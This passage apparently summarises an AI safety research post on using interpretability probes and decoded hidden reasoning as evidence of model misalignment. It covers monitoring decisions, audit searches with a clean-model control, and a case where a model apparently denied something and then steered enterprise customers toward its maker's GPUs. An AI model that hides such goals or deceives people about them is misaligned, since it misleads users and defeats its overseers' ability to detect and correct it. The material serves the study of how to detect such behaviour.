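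The argument is about whether evidence persuades people, and good evidence can fail to do that. A developer who trusts a probe can still use it to decide when to watch the model more closely, or can promise in advance to stop using any model the probe flags. Redwood Research also accepts that internal evidence could persuade people if it predicted behaviour well. For instance, if a tool appeared to decode a model's hidden reasoning, people could compare the decoded plans with what the model then did.

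The post suggests using internal evidence to find inputs on which the model visibly misbehaves. It warns against searching too hard, because enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. An auditor can guard against this by running the same search on a clean model. In the Bird Labs case, if a probe had flagged the denials, the auditor could have responded by trying many subjects under both account settings. People who distrusted the probe could then have seen the model recommend Bird Labs to enterprise customers who asked about GPUs.
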